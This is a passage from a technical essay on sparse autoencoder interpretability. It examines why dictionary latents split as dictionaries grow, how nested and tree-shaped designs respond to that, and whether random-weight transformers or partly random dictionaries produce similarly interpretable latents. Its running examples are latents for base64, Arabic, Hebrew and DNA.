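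### A fixed set of features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that dictionary learning would find given a large enough dictionary. Many of these "true features" would lie in clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it covers a cluster with one broad latent. Larger dictionaries show the same features at a finer resolution.

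If the conjecture is right, choosing exactly the right dictionary size would matter less than it seems, and a small dictionary could summarize a large model. It would also explain the strange " P" latent as a blend of several interpretable ones.

The finer latents often make different predictions. A/0/341 promotes general mathematical words after "the". A/2/15021, which responds to "the" in writing about machine learning, promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Another A/2 latent, for abstract algebra and topology, promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". An autoencoder that cut broad latents into arbitrary pieces would be unlikely to produce predictions that fit each subject so well.

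Even so, the authors did not treat the conjecture as settled, and they allowed that the question of how many features is correct might not be well posed.

### The sparsity penalty

A larger dictionary might also split latents simply because the training loss rewards it. Using base64 as an example, Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a latent for base64 and another for ASCII in base64, even though having both would seem natural.

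His argument uses a condition that any two latents *d* and *j* must meet if no small change to the dictionary can lower the loss. Let *θ* be the angle between their decoder directions. Take the tokens on which *d* is off, and divide *j*'s activation on each by *j*'s average over all tokens. For two sparse latents, the condition implies that

$$\min\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j}\;\le\;1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j}$$

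Let *d* be a general base64 latent and *j* a latent for ASCII in base64. Whenever *d* is off, the text isn't base64, so *j* is off too. Both ends of the range are then zero, which means cos *θ* must be 1. The two latents would need exactly the same direction, and the dictionary could merge them. Separate latents for letters and digits can have almost any angle between them, because when the letter latent is off, the digit latent is sometimes zero and sometimes far above its average.

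Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described, satisfies the condition in a similar way, because the general latent stops firing wherever a narrower one fires. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one category left over for everything the narrower latents don't cover.

A/1's lack of a general base64 latent is therefore weak evidence that the transformer lacks a general base64 feature. Even if the transformer had one, the training loss would still lead a large enough dictionary to divide it among several latents.

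Dorrell also shows that splitting need not stop at any natural set of features. If two latents are active on the same token, a single new latent pointing along their sum can reconstruct that token's activations with a smaller penalty. With enough latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent, so the dictionary could become little more than a list of the training data. Extra latents stop helping only when the reconstruction error on every data point falls below a threshold set by the penalty. The transformer may still have a fixed set of features, but enlarging the dictionary would not be a reliable way to find it.

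These results apply to an optimal dictionary, which A/1's simple encoder may not achieve. Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. He did find violations when he ran the same autoencoder on French and German Wikipedia or on code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

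### Stitching and meta-latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries find new information or only divide up the information smaller ones already captured. They studied eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Stitching adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the latent overlaps with what the smaller dictionary already represents. Testing every combination would take too long, so a latent in the GPT-2 dictionaries was classified as "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. The rest, called "reconstruction latents", are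 swapped in for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents were novel by this measure. One responded to "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries therefore miss some things completely, rather than representing everything in less detail.

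Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that they combine concepts as well as divide them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A dictionary with one latent per feature needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though the model has six features.

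To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

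Leask and colleagues concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size that suits their task. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' decoder directions. Separate features can also share a part. If the transformer had distinct features for letters and digits in base64, their directions would still overlap because they promote similar tokens, and a meta-SAE would probably find a "base64" part in both.

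Researchers could apply stitching to the 2023 dictionaries by adding A/1/1544 to A/0 and checking whether the error on encoded text falls. If it does, A/1/1544 captures something that A/0/45 missed.

### A continuous family

Splitting could also continue because the underlying feature is a continuous family of directions rather than a single one. Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility of such "feature manifolds", which no finite list of latents describes uniquely.

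In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent covered a shorter arc. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents, though the data contained only one circle. The boundaries between these specific-looking latents would be arbitrary.

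This could waste much of a large dictionary. In one simulation, so many latents went to a single common manifold that a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. But when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders divided the circle less finely. The researchers could not say which case real models resemble.

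In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026) distinguish this tiling from a more compact solution, in which a small group of latents spans the whole manifold. They find that sparse autoencoders mix the two, so a single latent rarely shows the continuous structure.

### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

If the training loss causes the splitting, changing the loss should allow broad and narrow latents to exist together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. The loss adds up the squared errors from all these attempts:

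$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2$$

Here **x̂**_m is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the set *M* contains the sizes of the nested dictionaries.

A simple example shows why a nested autoencoder keeps a broad latent. Suppose the activations on a base64 digit are **p** + **c**, where **p** is a general base64 direction, **c** is the detail for digits, and the two are perpendicular with length one. Once an ordinary autoencoder has a digit latent that covers both parts, it can turn the general latent off without increasing its reconstruction error. In a nested autoencoder whose smallest dictionary contains only a latent for **p**, turning that latent off raises the smallest dictionary's squared error from 1 to 2.

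In a toy model with a known hierarchy, the nested autoencoder recovered both parent and child features, while an ordinary one showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, the nested version reduced absorption and did better on tests of probing and concept removal, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. The researchers still choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, which affect how broad the earliest latents are.

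Other designs build in the hierarchy more explicitly. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each top-level latent has its own set of low-level latents. The matching-pursuit autoencoder of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. When Cao and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but was worse than an ordinary autoencoder on splitting and absorption.

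The paper's own Tree SAE assigns a parent to each narrower latent and sets the child to zero whenever the parent is off. It produced more parent–child pairs that passed the paper's direction test than the other designs did, and roughly matched the nested dictionaries on splitting and absorption. It also had more latents that never fired, and some of its pairs still failed the test.

A tree may be the wrong structure for describing how latents divide. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that latents for mathematics and physics both split and merged as the dictionary grew. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) also reports latents with several parents, and replaces the tree with a learned, more general graph of connections. A latent for digits in base64 could reasonably have two parents, one for base64 and one for digits.

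None of these designs guarantees a correct set of latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that nested dictionaries can still vary between training runs. They retrained one on Gemma 2 2B seven times, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions, and ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. This core is weaker evidence of a fixed set than it seems, because each run kept the previous core's encoder vectors fixed.

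### Which explanation fits base64

The continuous explanation doesn't fit the division between letters and digits well, because each character is one or the other. It could fit A/1/1544 better, because a file can mix text and other data in any proportion.

The sparsity penalty best explains why A/1 replaced the general base64 latent with three narrower ones. It also favours narrow latents that rarely fire together. The strongest examples for the letter and digit latents fit this pattern because they contain no encoded text, perhaps because A/1/1544 fires on those tokens instead. Counting how often any two of the three latents are active on the same token would test this.

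But the penalty doesn't determine where the divisions fall. For digits, the division follows a real regularity in the text, and the logit weights show that the transformer uses it. This supports the claim that splitting can reveal distinctions in the model, but not the stronger claim that there is a final list of them. The many base64 latents in A/2 would test the stronger claim better, but Bricken and colleagues don't describe them individually. Some might respond to particular kinds of file, such as encoded images, and others might not differ clearly in meaning.

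To test whether the transformer uses the distinction between two of these latents, one could replace both decoder directions with their average and measure the change in the transformer's predictions. For the letter and digit latents in A/1, this should make the transformer assign too much probability to digits after a single digit. If the same change to a pair in A/2 didn't change the predictions, the transformer probably doesn't use the distinction between them.

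## Chosen examples, random weights and random dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues describe the four latents as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". This does little to weaken the claims about those four, which the authors offer as an existence proof, because one good Arabic latent is enough to show that a dictionary can contain one. But the four examples don't show what the other 4,092 latents in A/1 are like.

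Even if the four latents were typical, they might not depend on anything the transformer learned. Arabic text differs from English text before any model processes it, so a dictionary trained on a transformer with random weights might also contain an Arabic latent.

### How typical are the four?

The team compared ordinary latents with neurons, leaving out the 460 latents (11% of A/1) that never or almost never fired. The results therefore describe a typical working latent.

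Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, was the blinded rater who scored 412 activation intervals from latents and neurons. He based each interpretation partly on the tokens that the latent or neuron promoted, and gave points for five things:

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit of the most active tokens | 0–5 |
| Fit of the promoted tokens | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens didn't fit, whether their weights were clearly separate from the rest | 0–1 |
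| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the single point applies only when the promoted tokens do not get full marks. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score of 0 means that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis.

He rated only two or three of the 11 intervals for each latent or neuron. He also judged his own interpretations, partly against the promoted tokens he had used to form them. Ratings from a second person working only from the written interpretations would have been a stricter test. These weaknesses make the 12 less reliable as an absolute score, but they are a poor explanation for so large a gap between latents and neurons.

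Bricken adds in his thesis that every latent had an equal chance of being sampled. If the latents that matter most to the model were harder to interpret than the rest, the median might not show it. When the team browsed the most active latents, however, they seemed easier to interpret.

To cover more latents, the researchers had Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, write a description of each latent from up to 49 examples. In a fresh conversation, Claude used the description to predict the latent's activation on every token of 60 new nine-token passages. Twenty of these passages contained the tokens that most strongly activate the latent, but in other contexts, so a description that named the token but missed the context would score worse. The predictions correlated better with the real activations for latents than for neurons.

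The 60 passages contain far more active tokens than ordinary text. When the team reweighted them to match ordinary text, many latents' scores fell close to zero, because nearly all the weight was then on text where the latent is inactive and even a few false positives greatly lower a score. The unweighted result shows that Claude could often recognise what activates a latent, but not that its descriptions would make reliable detectors.

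Claude also judged whether tokens were likely to come next when a latent fired. Half of the 100 tokens were random, and half had the 10th to 60th highest logit weights. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. However, Claude had seen each latent's top ten promoted tokens when it wrote the description, so the 74% overstates how well someone could predict a latent's effects from its activations alone.

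### How much of the layer the dictionary captures

Individual latents could be clear while the dictionary as a whole missed most of what the MLP layer does. To check this, the team measured the average prediction loss *L* with the real neuron activations, with the autoencoder's reconstruction and with all the activations set to zero. The share of the layer's contribution that the dictionary recovers is

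$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{real}}}$$

For A/1 this is 79%. A/5, with 131,072 latents, reached 94.5%.

The team considers such percentages overestimates, because a model with its MLP layer zeroed may be an especially bad baseline. In an invented example, the loss is 3.50 with the real activations, 3.71 with the reconstruction and 4.50 with zeros, so the dictionary recovers 79%. If the baseline instead fixed each neuron at its average and gave a loss of 4.00, the same reconstruction would recover only 58%. They also found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages.

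The four latents are rarely active, so they contribute very little to the 79% figure. That figure is evidence about the rest of the dictionary, and it could be this high even if the four latents were not interpretable.

### A transformer with shuffled weights

In a neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, because several of its methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

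Bricken and colleagues had run a test of this kind in 2023. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in transformer A and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Each matrix kept the same numbers, so any difference from A/1 must come from how training had arranged them.

Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. The team could make little sense of this second group. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

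In the automated test, Claude predicted activations from descriptions, and the median score was higher for the shuffled transformer than for A/1. This seems to be because single-token latents are very easy to describe. The researchers counted a latent as single-token if the same token was the most active one in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled transformer had more of these latents, and they were purer, with some firing on the same token even at their weakest. Among the remaining latents, A/1 scored higher, and the shuffled transformer's latents scored about as badly as neurons.

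The two models differed on the tests that involved the output. Claude's median accuracy at recognising promoted tokens was 74% for A/1 and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled transformer. Jermyn's ratings also favoured A/1. A shuffled latent cannot get points for sensible promoted tokens, so its maximum score is 11 out of 14, however clear its activations are.

### Random weights in larger models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of public language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each model:

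- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar version that kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- a control that used the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test, which uses highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random scores was wider in the smaller models.

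Heap and colleagues say that such scores effectively distinguished random from trained one-layer transformers in 2023. That fits the test on promoted tokens, but not the test on activations, where the shuffled model had the higher median.

The control suggests why random models do so well. Random weights still give every occurrence of "small" the same starting vector, and the control takes even that away. Heap and colleagues also show that sparse structure in the input can survive random processing. Let the input be **x** = *D***z** plus noise, where **z** is a sparse list of features and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives

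$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+\text{noise}$$

A random weight matrix *W* keeps the same sparse features and changes only their directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network also made unstructured input easier to reconstruct sparsely, so part of the structure an autoencoder finds may come from the network's design.

To see what the scores had missed, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token *t* in the latent's strongest examples, the entropy is

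$$-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, where latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still easy to describe.

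Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly accepted the results but blamed the scoring. One correctly pointed out that the latents from random models shown in the paper's appendix were all single-token ones. The appendix shows nine, and each fires on one token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Stark", in its strongest examples. Another commenter was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data instead of the model. The two replies are compatible, because a latent for "papers" can be real without showing anything about what the model learned.

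### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also tests randomisation, but keeps the trained model, either Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3 8B, and randomises part of the autoencoder. Its frozen-decoder baseline keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The soft-frozen version lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting value at 0.8 or above. The frozen-encoder baseline fixes the random weights used to determine when a latent fires, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

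Two of their tests on Gemma show how much the choice of baseline matters:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test replaces some latents' values on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The paper also reports 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 for classifiers that read a concept from a single latent.

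Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, the soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to the fully trained autoencoder in the table, is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal.

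Both decoder baselines also leave the encoder free to train. The encoder determines which text activates a latent, which is what the interpretability test measures. The baseline with a frozen encoder is a harsher comparison, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

Dictionaries of somewhat different quality may also get similar scores because the test is too imprecise to separate them. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three random seeds each, and the automated interpretability score could not reliably distinguish the variants.

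The paper's synthetic experiment avoids this ambiguity because the true features are known. The researchers placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and made some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. About 39% of the synthetic features were more common than Arabic script is in the Pile, so the three weaker designs would probably have missed a feature as rare as Arabic. A/1 did find an Arabic latent, perhaps because it had 512 dimensions rather than 100. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

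### Could the four have appeared anyway?

Bricken and colleagues don't report looking for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA or base64 in the shuffled transformer's dictionary. The risk probably differs among the four, because a complete Arabic or Hebrew letter reveals its script by itself, while recognising DNA or base64 usually takes several tokens.

The most doubtful cases are narrow latents that accompany the main ones. A/1/1016 fires on the single token `\xd7`, much as the shuffled transformer's latents fire on "span" or "file". Its activations are therefore not evidence that the transformer learned anything about Hebrew.

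The main Arabic latent is different because it fires on many tokens, and shuffling the embedding matrix makes those tokens' starting vectors unrelated. If 25 equally common tokens produced perpendicular activity patterns of equal length, one shared direction could have a cosine of only 0.2 with each, and explain 4% of each pattern's squared length. The autoencoder would do better with separate latents for the most common tokens.

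But even with random weights, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. Arabic passages contain many `\xd8` and `\xd9` tokens, so a latent that responded to information from these two tokens could mark Arabic passages in an untrained transformer. The same could happen with DNA, which also reuses a small set of short tokens. It seems less likely for base64, which uses a much larger set of fragments.

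Researchers could easily check this by finding the latent in the shuffled dictionary that correlates best with each proxy and comparing that correlation with the one for A/1's latent. They could also build a detector that looks up how often each token belongs to the context and ignores the preceding tokens. If the shuffled dictionary or the lookup table did nearly as well as A/1, researchers could learn little about training from the four latents' specificity and sensitivity.

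Such a result would not undermine the evidence from output effects. A transformer with shuffled weights would not be expected to promote Arabic tokens when an Arabic latent fires, but transformer A does, and its DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents also promote tokens that fit their own contexts. Random weights can't explain that match. It could still reflect fairly simple token statistics, because a trained model also learns that Arabic bytes tend to follow Arabic bytes. The DNA latent gives better evidence of something beyond these statistics, since it often starts firing only after the first few tokens of a sequence and helps to predict the bases after `5'-`.

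The output effects are also evidence against a purely random dictionary. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to A/1/3450's direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.16 with it. It would have only about a sixth of the latent's effect on Arabic tokens, which would be hard to distinguish from interference. The separate peak of Arabic tokens in the real latent's logit weights therefore suggests that training moved its direction a long way towards something the transformer uses. However, a direction with a cosine of 0.6 would still have more than half of the effect and might well show a separate peak too, so the peak doesn't establish whether the autoencoder found the transformer's own direction for Arabic or one moderately close to it.
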